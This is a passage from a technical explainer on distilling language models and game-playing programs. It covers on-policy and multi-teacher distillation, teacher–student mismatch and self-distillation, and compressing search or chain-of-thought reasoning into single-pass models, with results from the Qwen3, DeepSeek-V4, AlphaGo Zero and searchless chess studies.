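Both are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In step 3, the student gets a reward of −1.25 if it wrote "so" and +0.98 if it wrote "wait". It writes "so" 70% of the time, so its average reward is −0.58, the negative of the reverse divergence. Grading only the token that the student wrote therefore gives the right result on average, with some noise.

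The two divergences can favour very different students. Suppose a teacher solves a type of equation by factoring or by substitution about equally often, and guesses once in a thousand attempts. A student that always factors has a reverse divergence of 0.69, but an infinite forward divergence because the student never substitutes. A student that factors, substitutes and guesses equally often has a reverse divergence of 1.67 and a forward divergence of 0.40. Reducing the reverse divergence therefore suits a small student that can master one good method but not all of them.

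Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the grading with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It gave the wrong final answer no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from what the student had already written. Reinforcement learning would have given every token in the attempt the same low score. The teacher can also start grading before the student has finished.

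The usual version scores each token only by how well the student and teacher agree at that point, ignoring the token's effect on later ones. Czarnecki and colleagues found that such updates lack the term for this effect. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that counting later tokens would be more mathematically correct, but found no improvement from doing so in practice.

The teacher also grades only what the student writes, so a student that never writes "wait" never gets rewarded for it. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on a teacher's text first, so that it produces the right kinds of token at least occasionally. They also need access to the teacher's probabilities, which aren't included in its finished text.

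### The Qwen comparison and its replication

The best-known comparison of training compute is in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from its teachers' outputs. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming questions.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
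|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | 55.6% | 42.0% | not given |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test in the table and used a tenth of the computing time. The Qwen team also measured pass@64 on the two AIME tests. Reinforcement learning left it unchanged, as Yue and colleagues' results would suggest, while distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on one test and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the other. The team takes the rise as a sign that the student can now explore more widely. But each test has only 30 problems, so each rise is one more problem solved.

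The 1,800 hours cover the last stage of training and presumably exclude the training of the teacher, a model with 32 or 235 billion parameters that had been through reinforcement learning. In the earlier formula, these hours belong inside the bracket, with the terms that recur for each student. The Qwen team could spread the compute used for exploration over six smaller models.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the distillation half of this comparison. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples written by QwQ-32B, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that distillation took about a ninth of the computation that further fine-tuning would have needed to reach 70%, or a thirtieth if a teacher also had to write the extra examples. The estimate includes running the teacher to grade the attempts,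 but not training the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab did not run either alternative. It estimated the compute needed for further fine-tuning by extending a trend from 400,000 examples to two million, and it took the reinforcement learning result from Qwen's report. The replication confirms that the method can reach about 70% with little compute, but only Qwen has measured the tenfold saving over reinforcement learning.

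A second experiment by Thinking Machines Lab directly compares finding a strategy with copying it. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final level. The copy reached the same level in fewer than ten, and the lab estimates that it used between a fiftieth and a hundredth of the computation. Teacher and student had the same design and starting weights, so the teacher's only advantage was that it had already found the strategy. This makes the experiment much better evidence for the difference between finding and copying than the published training costs of R1 and s1, although the total computation for the first student would still include the teacher's 70 steps.

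The student also needed few questions. In another run, Thinking Machines Lab trained it on a single problem about a limit, with 256 attempts in each of 20 steps, and it came close to its teacher's AIME score. Memorising the answer to that problem would not have helped on AIME, so the student apparently learned a general way of working from the teacher's preferences across the 5,120 graded attempts.

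### Merging several specialists

In 2026 developers began using the method to combine the skills of several models, not only to make small ones. A model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then programming, then tool use tends to lose some of each skill as it learns the next. Several laboratories now train a separate specialist for each field and have one student learn from all of them.

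*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek-AI's later models, describes this in most detail. For the previous version, V3.2, the developers had used a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" that stage. More than ten specialist teachers graded one student, which minimised

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

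where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The mathematics specialist is meant to guide the student on mathematics, and the programming specialist on code.

DeepSeek-AI still trains each specialist in its own field, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The specialists explore during reinforcement learning, and the final model learns by copying them.

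DeepSeek-AI's version compares the whole distribution over more than 100,000 possible tokens instead of grading only the token the student wrote, which the developers found noisy and often unstable. Storing every teacher's full distribution would take too much space, so they save the output of each teacher's last hidden layer and recompute the probabilities during training. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in smaller experiments, reported in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, that grading one sampled token worked about as well as comparing up to 64. Their student had 1.5 billion parameters and one teacher, so the extra precision may matter only for much larger models or for several teachers.

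Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the company's community blog, summarises how other laboratories use the method. The usual name for the version with several teachers, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, comes from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also learned from more than ten specialists. GLM-5's training used a final round of distillation to restore skills that had faded between stages of reinforcement learning, with an earlier version of the model as the teacher. The teachers in these projects are usually the same size as the student, so their advantage is extra practice in one field.

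Thinking Machines Lab tested this kind of repair on a smaller scale while building an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on those documents alone raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data limited the loss, giving 36% on the documents and 79% on instructions. The lab then had the new model attempt ordinary requests and trained it on the original Qwen3-8B's grades, which raised the scores to 41% and 83%.

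Merging may not work as well outside the fields in which the teachers grade. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained students on fairly narrow sets of problems and then tested them on unfamiliar ones. The 8-billion-parameter students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on familiar kinds of mathematics problems, but on harder competition problems they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from.

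Part of this loss follows from how the researchers sorted the tests. They counted a test as familiar only if all three of their specialists, trained by reinforcement learning, had kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it. At least one specialist had therefore already become worse on each unfamiliar test, and we might expect students to inherit that decline. But inheritance doesn't explain all of the loss, because a student of Qwen3-32B, a larger model that did better than the student's starting point on the hard problems, still ended up 3.7% below that starting point on average.

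The students forgot less than models trained by reinforcement learning. When trained on a mixture of several problem sets, students of several teachers lost 11.2 percentage points on the unfamiliar tests, while models trained on the same mixtures by reinforcement learning lost 15.7. This supports DeepSeek-AI's decision to replace reinforcement learning with distillation. Better teachers and broader training data together eliminated the loss. The laboratories presumably train on much broader data than these experiments used.

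Combining skills was harder. One student learned programming from one teacher and how to handle long documents from another. It improved on all three tests of the separate skills, but it did about as well as before training on programming tasks that involved long documents, and worse than either teacher. In the three combinations the researchers tried, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on tasks that needed both skills. A merged model may therefore have each specialist's skills but be unable to use them together.

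### Stronger teachers that teach nothing

A teacher with higher scores does not always help. Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-AI's 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics with each of two teachers. One was JustRL, a copy of the student after further reinforcement learning. The other was DeepSeek-AI's 7-billion-parameter student, which scored slightly higher than JustRL. Training with JustRL closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher, while training with the larger model brought no improvement.

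They then reversed the experiment, making JustRL the student and having a teacher grade its attempts. When the teacher was the model JustRL had been trained from, JustRL lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter teacher had almost the same effect, even though it was better at mathematics than JustRL. JustRL's agreement with the teacher increased while its performance got worse.

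Li and colleagues conclude that a useful teacher must reason similarly to the student and know something the student has not met in training. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models had both learned from the same 800,000 samples, so the larger one's preferences may have contained little that was new to the smaller one. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model further trained with reinforcement learning was a much better teacher. In these experiments, exploration affected a teacher's usefulness more than size did.

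"New knowledge" is only a partial explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter model can solve many problems that the smaller one can't. The larger model also tended to give correct attempts higher average grades than wrong ones, just as the successful teacher did. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger model's grades pull the student in different directions at different tokens and so partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

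A mismatch in style is easier to repair. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned poorly from a 4-billion-parameter teacher that reasoned differently. When Li and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, on-policy distillation worked much better and reached a higher final score. Asking questions in the format used in the teacher's training also helped. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Qwen's models for images and text, both train small students on the teacher's text first and then on the students' own.

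### Grading an attempt that has gone wrong

DAgger assumes that the teacher can choose the right action in any situation the student reaches. A language model may not be able to, because it was trained to continue its own kind of text, and a student's failed attempt can be unlike anything it would write.

*O$^2$PD* (2026) measured this with a 4-billion-parameter teacher that solved 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems and a 1.7-billion-parameter student that solved 73.8%. When the teacher finished solutions that the student had begun, it solved fewer problems the longer the student's opening was. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separated good openings from bad ones and found a marked decline when the student's attempt ended in a wrong answer.

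Li and colleagues ran a similar test on student attempts of more than 16,000 tokens. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after the first 1,000 tokens, but only two points higher when it took over after 16,000. Students did best when their attempts were capped at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With caps of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable and broke down late in the run. The instability began at the ends of the attempts and spread towards the beginning.

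*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) calls the problem prefix failure and explains how it distorts the grades. Suppose a student writes early on that 7 × 8 is 54. At the next token, the teacher's probability is divided between continuing with 54, as the text so far suggests, and stopping to correct the mistake. If the teacher would write "wait" 30% of the time and the student 1% of the time, "wait" earns a large reward, about +3.4. But the student gets that reward in only one attempt out of a hundred. In the other 99 it gets a mild penalty for continuing, and the teacher may then assign a high probability to every later token that is consistent with 54. In the worst case, the student repeats the same sentence over and over, the teacher also assigns a high probability to further repetition, and the penalty disappears.

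Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* grades a failed attempt only up to the point where the teacher's judgement becomes unreliable. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to finish the student's openings before it grades anything. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the student an extra reward for tokens that make the teacher's predictions of what comes next more confident. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on six mathematics and programming tests by 2.6 points over ordinary on-policy distillation, and by 4.9 points on the 2026 AIME when answers could run to 39,000 tokens.

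The method may work less well on tasks with tools, because mistakes can compound over many turns. Li and colleagues doubt that it will extend easily to such tasks, but they tested only mathematics. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the standard loss is also a weakness in long tasks because it gives every token equal weight, although some tokens matter far more for what follows and some are beyond what the student can currently learn. However, Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite two earlier projects that reported strong results on tasks with several turns.

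### A teacher that has seen the answer

A model can also act as its own teacher if the grading copy has extra information, such as a worked solution to the problem. This is called privileged self-distillation. It doesn't need a stronger model, and the student and teacher should reason in similar ways because they are the same model.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that on-policy self-distillation made reasoning models worse. They trained five models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on three mathematics competitions. All five lost accuracy. The smallest model did worst, falling from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, while the least affected model lost less than one percentage point.

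The harm came from showing the teacher the worked solution, not from the method of grading. When a larger model graded the 1.7-billion-parameter student without seeing the solution, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same model could see the solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

Kaur and colleagues traced the effect to particular words. An ordinary teacher tends to reward tokens such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which a reasoning model produces when it starts to check or reconsider its work. A teacher given the solution doesn't need to reconsider, so it assigns those tokens low probabilities and the student learns to avoid them. With the solution, the teacher wrote much shorter answers and was still often right. The student also learned to write shorter answers, but it didn't have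 the solution, so it lost the chance to find its own mistakes.

This is another case of the imitation gap that Weihs and colleagues described. It also shows how a concise teacher can harm a student that still needs the longer route, although Kaur and colleagues did not test a teacher whose conciseness came only from being more capable.

The loss appeared mainly when the models could write long answers. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as before or better, since shorter answers are an advantage under a tight limit. At 32,000 tokens or more, they matched the original models or fell behind. Models that don't write long traces were safer to train this way, and two of them improved slightly on a number puzzle.

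Giving the teacher some kinds of extra information may be harmless even for a reasoning model. According to Hugging Face, the programming-software company Cursor trains its model Composer 2.5 by giving the teacher a hint describing the desired behaviour. A student can learn that behaviour without seeing the hint, but it can't learn to know the solution to a problem it has never met.

### Adding rewards to the grades

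A student trained only to match its teacher gets no signal to improve further once the two agree. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning over the course of training. Students improved quickly with distillation, then levelled off and sometimes declined, while reinforcement learning was slower but kept improving them. When the researchers added the two losses in equal parts, performance still fell late in training. They suspect that the student settles near its teacher early on and the rewards are then too weak to move it. Schmitt and colleagues had earlier faced a similar problem in games and solved it by gradually reducing the teacher's influence.

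Distilled RL, the method that Wang, Li and colleagues propose, lets the reward decide whether an attempt was good and uses the teacher only to decide which tokens deserve the credit. Each attempt has a value $A$, the same comparison of rewards as in R1-Zero's training. If $A$ is positive, the method multiplies it at each token by a weight

$$w_t = \frac{\rho_t}{(\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_n)^{1/n}}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{P_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{P_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

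after limiting extreme values of $\rho_t$. If $A$ is zero or negative, every weight is 1 and the teacher has no influence. Otherwise a token that the teacher liked would get an especially large penalty whenever the attempt failed.

For example, a correct attempt might have a value of +1.73 and only two tokens. The teacher gives the first token the same probability as the student does, so $\rho_1$ is 1, and gives the second a quarter of the student's probability, so $\rho_2$ is 0.25. Dividing each ratio by the square root of their product, 0.5, gives weights of 2 and 0.5. Multiplying the value by these weights gives the first token a credit of 3.46 and the second 0.87. Without the division, a teacher with an unfamiliar style would shrink the credit for nearly every token, because it would give most of the student's wording a low probability.

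Distilled RL raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter student from 46.3% to 59.0%, using a Qwen3-8B teacher trained with reinforcement learning. That gain was three points larger than the gain from on-policy distillation. The advantage was 1.7 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and largest, at 4.7 points, for DeepSeek-AI's 1.5-billion-parameter student, whose way of reasoning differed most from the teacher's.

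Unlike in plain distillation, a student that fails every attempt at a question learns nothing from it, even if the teacher can solve it. Wang, Li and colleagues expect habits learned on easier questions to help with the hard ones, but the student has to solve some questions first.

Other methods also aim to take the student past its teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) starts from a reference model, such as the teacher before its reinforcement learning, and pushes the student further in the direction the teacher moved from it. Distilled RL scored higher than this method in Wang, Li and colleagues' comparison. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter student overtook an 8-billion-parameter teacher on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With ordinary on-policy distillation,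 training on the same puzzles collapsed midway and the student never caught up with the teacher.

### Is the student still passive?

A student trained this way is not passive in the strict sense, and neither is one trained with reinforcement learning. The teacher grades what the student writes, so two students with the same teacher and the same questions will train on different text.

However, the student doesn't have to seek reward. The basic loss doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right, as the ice cube example showed, so the student, unlike R1-Zero, can learn from a question even if all its attempts fail. The student produces the situations, and the teacher, which has already done the exploring, grades the student's attempts. In Distilled RL, by contrast, the student has to succeed by itself before the teacher's grades are used.

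How much the student acts during training depends on the task. When it attempts a mathematics problem, it only writes text, which changes nothing outside the model. In the tasks from *Dense Is Not Enough*, the student takes an action at every turn and sees the result, so it is fully an agent during training, even if people later use it only to answer questions.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher therefore does most of the exploration. As with DAgger, however, the teacher has to be running to grade each new student's attempts, so an archive of its work is not enough.

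## Replacing search with a single pass

A student trained by on-policy distillation may still write thousands of tokens before it answers each question. It would use much less compute if it could immediately give the answer that its teacher reaches after a long search. Board games are a good place to measure how much performance would be lost, because researchers can switch off a program's search and leave its network unchanged.

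Search in a board game, like a reasoning trace, adds computation but no evidence, because the rules determine what every move leads to. In principle, a network could therefore learn to choose the best move without searching.

### Search as a teacher

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a network to copy a search program that played Hex. In this game, two players place stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The program used Monte Carlo tree search. It simulated 10,000 games from the current position, more often trying moves that had gone well so far, and then played the move it had tried most often.

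The researchers trained one student on only the move that the search chose and another on the share of simulations that each move received. Both students predicted the search's choice about equally often, but the second was stronger by about 50 Elo points, where a lead of 200 points means winning roughly three games in four. As in Rusu and colleagues' Atari experiments, the student can learn from the fuller target which mistakes matter. After further training with DAgger, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so the two were about equally strong, although the network ran no simulations.

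Anthony and colleagues then put the network inside the search. In each simulation, the improved search follows the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{r_a}{n_a} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_a}} + w\,\frac{P_S(a)}{n_a+1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of simulations that have reached the position, $n_a$ the number that then tried move $a$, and $r_a$ their total reward. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves rarely tried. The third is a bonus based on $P_S(a)$, the probability the student gives the move. Both $c$ and $w$ are constants, and the researchers set $w$ to 100. If the student gives a move a probability of 0.3, the bonus is 3 after nine tries and 0.03 after 999. The student's probabilities therefore guide the search at first, and the simulation results gradually outweigh them.

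The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search, although consulting the network halved its speed. Doubling the plain search's simulations would have given it a win rate of only 56%.

A stronger search can train a stronger student, so the process can repeat. Anthony and colleagues call this expert iteration:

1. The current student plays games against itself, which supply a varied set of positions.
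2. A search guided by the student chooses a move in each position.
3. A new student learns to predict those choices.
4. The new student guides the next search.

Without step 4, the procedure is DAgger with a fixed search program as the teacher. With step 4, later students easily beat the searches that trained earlier ones. The final search won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. MoHex 1.0 is an early version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009.

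The student surpassed its first teacher, a plain search, because it was then used to guide the next search. The guided search found moves that the plain search would have missed, and the next student learned to copy them. This method requires continual exploration during training, but the finished student can still choose moves without search.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues independently developed the same loop for Go and ran it with about 100,000 times as much computation. DeepMind (2017) described the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, as its own teacher. It began with random play and used no human games.

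Its network takes a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move and a value $v$, which estimates who will win. Training minimises

$$L = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and $\pi_a$ is the probability that the search gave to move $a$, based on how often it tried it. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The network therefore learns to predict both the search's choices and the winner. The next search uses the move probabilities to decide where to look and the values to judge the positions it reaches.

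After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. In a tournament, it had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search.

For a player whose rating is $d$ points lower than the opponent's, the expected score per game is

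$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network without search would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program. The formula is not reliable over so large a gap, but search was clearly responsible for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength, even after 40 days of training the network to do without it.

The later network compares better with older programs. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 and ran its search on 176 processors. The later network almost matched that rating with one pass per move. As in Hex, a single pass can compete with a search from an earlier stage of development, even when it is much weaker than the search that trained it.

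### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to distil a search program into a network that doesn't search. The teacher was Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor.

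The largest student is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It takes a position and one legal move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. The student scores every legal move, typically about 30, using one pass for each, and plays the best. It never examines the opponent's replies.

The student solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required a sequence of correct moves, while Stockfish solved 99.8%. Memorization can't explain the student's result, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data.

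The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues held between programs. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on it. Both ran 400 simulations per move when they used search.

| | With search | Network alone, using move probabilities | Network alone, using values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2,470 | 1,777 | 1,992 |
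| Leela Chess Zero | 2,858 | 2,292 | 2,418 |
| Stockfish 16, and the student trained on it | 2,711 | – | 2,299 |

Removing search lowered the rating by 410 to 700 points. The student would be expected to score eight or nine points in 100 games against its teacher. It was rated about 300 points higher than AlphaZero's network playing without search, and its puzzle score almost equalled the 95.6% that AlphaZero achieved with search.

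Ruoss and colleagues also tested the student against people on Lichess, where it reached a rating of 2,895 at fast chess, a grandmaster's level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. To explain the gap, the researchers suggest that people often resign lost positions that a program would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

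The other qualification is that the student had some help from search when it played on Lichess. In an overwhelmingly won position, it may rate several moves almost equally and switch between plans without finishing the game. So when its five best moves all had a winning chance above 99%, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them. They also added a rule to help it avoid draws by repetition, because its input doesn't include earlier positions.

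The training target made a large difference in the same project's smaller networks. A student with nine million parameters solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles when it learned the value of every move, but 65.7% when it learned only Stockfish's best move. Further tests suggested that much of the advantage comes from the number of labels, because one position supplies about 30 move values but only one best move. Because Stockfish also labelled moves that good players would never make, the student that learned move values avoided the gaps in the data that hurt Ostrovski and colleagues' passive networks.

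It is unclear whether larger students would close the remaining gap. Going from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points in the tournament. Better designs may help more. Ruoss and colleagues say that ChessFormer, a transformer the Leela Chess Zero team adapted to chess, outperforms their own networks at a similar size with less computation.

### Language models that skip the working

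Language models offer the same choice between answering at once and working towards an answer, though the working is written text. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, taught models to do without it by removing it a little at a time. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the written steps before an answer.)

To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a model first learns to write the partial products, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408. Once it can do this, the researchers delete the first token of the working from the training examples and continue training. They keep deleting tokens until only the question and the answer are left. If the working consists of tokens $z_1$ to $z_m$ and they have removed the first $s$, the loss is

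$$L = -\log P_S(z_{s+1},\dots,z_m,\,y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. Each deletion disturbs the training, so the researchers reset the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, every time. They also occasionally removed a few extra tokens early, to prepare the model for the next stage.

The table compares models trained to answer directly, models that write out their working, and models trained with the working gradually removed. GPT-2 Small has only 117 million parameters. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems.

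| Task and model | Direct training | With written working | After gradual removal | Typical tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% | 46 |
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 100% | 95% | 74 |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 100% | 99% | 246 |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 41% | 30% | 24 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 74% | 31% | 24 |
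| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | 68% | 51% | 24 |

When multiplying nine-digit numbers, the model without written steps was 11 times as fast as the one with them and almost as accurate. The same network failed completely at this task when trained directly on questions and answers. The network was therefore able to multiply without written steps, but direct training didn't find the right weights. The model needed the steps only while it was learning, much as a student may need an agent's exploration only while its training data are being made.

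The results on word problems were weaker. Mistral lost a quarter of its accuracy, and Phi-3 gained almost nothing from gradual removal. Even in multiplication, GPT-2 Small couldn't internalise all the steps with 11-digit numbers, and its accuracy fell to zero when it had to answer without any of them.

Earlier, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained an extra network to predict the internal states of a teacher that wrote out its working, and gave those predictions to the student. The student reached 97% on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit. More recent methods often keep some intermediate steps but represent them as internal vectors instead of words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) gives the student a training signal for each of these hidden steps, which makes training more stable. Students trained with these methods write less, but they still do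 a series of computations before answering.

Another approach, System 2 distillation, removes all the working at once. The name comes from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. A model answers each question several times by some slow procedure. If most of the answers agree, the researchers discard the working and fine-tune the same model to give the majority answer directly. They don't need to know the correct answers.

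In experiments with Llama-2-70B-chat, this worked for several kinds of task. The model learned to ignore biased or irrelevant information in a question without first rewriting the question. It also learned to judge which of two chatbot answers was better without the slow procedure of writing a plan, assessing each answer on several criteria and combining the scores. The distilled model gave its verdict in a few words instead of several paragraphs, and was more accurate than the slow procedure in all eight subject areas tested. For answers to mathematics questions, it agreed with the reference verdicts 77% of the time, compared with 62% for the slow procedure and 60% for the original model.

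The method did not work for complex mathematical problems that the model had to solve step by step. So the model could learn to compare two mathematical answers in a single pass, but not to produce them. Comparing answers may depend mostly on recognising features such as a missing step, while solving a new problem requires working through the steps.

### Turning several agents into one

Some systems search by having several copies of a model debate a question. In each round, every copy reads the others' reasoning and revises its own. If five copies debate for three rounds, they write 15 reasoning traces for one question.

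In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained single models on records of such debates. They favoured traces in which a copy made a mistake, read a criticism and then reached the right answer. In their most reliable method, they also trained a separate model to score each reasoning step, then used reinforcement learning to train the student to write high-scoring steps.

The students were on average 4.8% more accurate than the same models without this training, and slightly less accurate than the full debate. They improved by 4% to 6% on the kinds of problem they had trained on, but by only 1% to 3% on others. When the number of debaters rose from five to ten or twenty, the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, did not improve and sometimes got worse, while a student with eight billion parameters improved modestly.

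When the training data came from AgentVerse, a different system of cooperating agents, the best method raised an eight-billion-parameter student's GSM8K score only from 88.17% to 88.53%. That is about five more problems solved out of 1,300, which could easily be chance.

The student in Luo and colleagues' work still writes out its reasoning, although they describe it as reproducing a debate in a single forward pass. In the example, it writes one trace instead of 15, so the saving comes from removing the other debaters. In a pilot study, students trained only on the final answers generalised poorly, which is consistent with the failure of System 2 distillation on mathematics.

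Instructions may be easier to compress than reasoning. *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao et al., 2025) trained an agent to behave as if its prompt still contained advice that had been removed. The teacher was the same model with advice in its prompt, such as descriptions of its tools or a reminder to remove duplicates from a list. A person then looked for remaining mistakes and wrote new hints for the next round. After three rounds, the agent made fewer errors on a set of tool-use tasks than one that had the hints in its prompt. It no longer had to read the advice at every step, but it still wrote out its reasoning and used its tools, because the same advice applied to many tasks while the data it looked up changed from task to task.

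### Why some computations resist

A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on another's result usually has to wait for a later layer. If the network has $L$ layers and writes $n$ tokens of working before its answer, the longest chain of layers leading to the first token of the answer is about

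$$L(n+1)$$

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so it can do at most 12 layers of computation in sequence if it answers immediately. If it writes 246 tokens of intermediate steps first, it can do almost 3,000, because each token it writes becomes an input for the next.

This matters only if the steps have to happen in sequence. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers involves 81 products of single digits, but none of them depends on the others, so a network can calculate them in parallel. The written working puts them in sequence because text has to be written in some order. Deng and colleagues' model also wrote its answer one digit at a time, starting from the right, so it had a further pass through the network for each digit and could deal with carrying as it went. An answer to a GSM8K problem is typically only two tokens long, which may be one reason removing the working did more harm there.

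By contrast, suppose a task is to scramble a number with a cryptographic function, then scramble the result, and so on for 1,000 rounds. Each round needs the previous result, and nobody knows a shortcut. A 12-layer network can't do this in one pass, however many examples it trains on, but it could do it by writing down each result.

Other long calculations do have shortcuts. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 takes 999 additions, or one multiplication and one division with the right formula. A chess student model's evaluation is a rougher shortcut. The model has learned which features of a position usually lead to a win, but it goes wrong where the result depends on exact calculation. In Go, a "ladder" is a chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board, and a single stone in its path can reverse the outcome. Human beginners learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues found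 that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of depth. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small chess network while keeping the number of parameters the same, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth helped up to a point, but the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. GPT-2 Small may have failed at 11-digit multiplication because it was too small overall, rather than because it had too few layers.

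Writing more tokens allows a model to do longer calculations, but it also has to use those tokens well. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) points out that a model writing left to right without backtracking can fail when an early choice decides the outcome. Reasoning models partly avoid this by detecting mistakes and starting again in the same trace, which a student that has to answer immediately cannot do.

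Developers can remove part of a model's written working rather than all of it. When Deng and colleagues did this for 11-digit multiplication, their model was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as one that wrote every step.

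## When the student has to act for itself

A student can multiply two numbers with only the question and enough computation. But a doctor treating a fever may need a blood test to distinguish between two infections that cause the same symptoms, because thinking for longer won't reveal which one the patient has.

### The value of a test

Suppose the two infections are equally likely, and each has a drug that cures it but does nothing for the other. A cure scores 1 and a failed treatment scores 0. A student that sees only the symptoms scores 0.5 on average, whether it always chooses the same drug or picks at random. Ordering a test that identifies the infection lowers the score by 0.05, so an agent that orders the test and then prescribes the matching drug scores 0.95.

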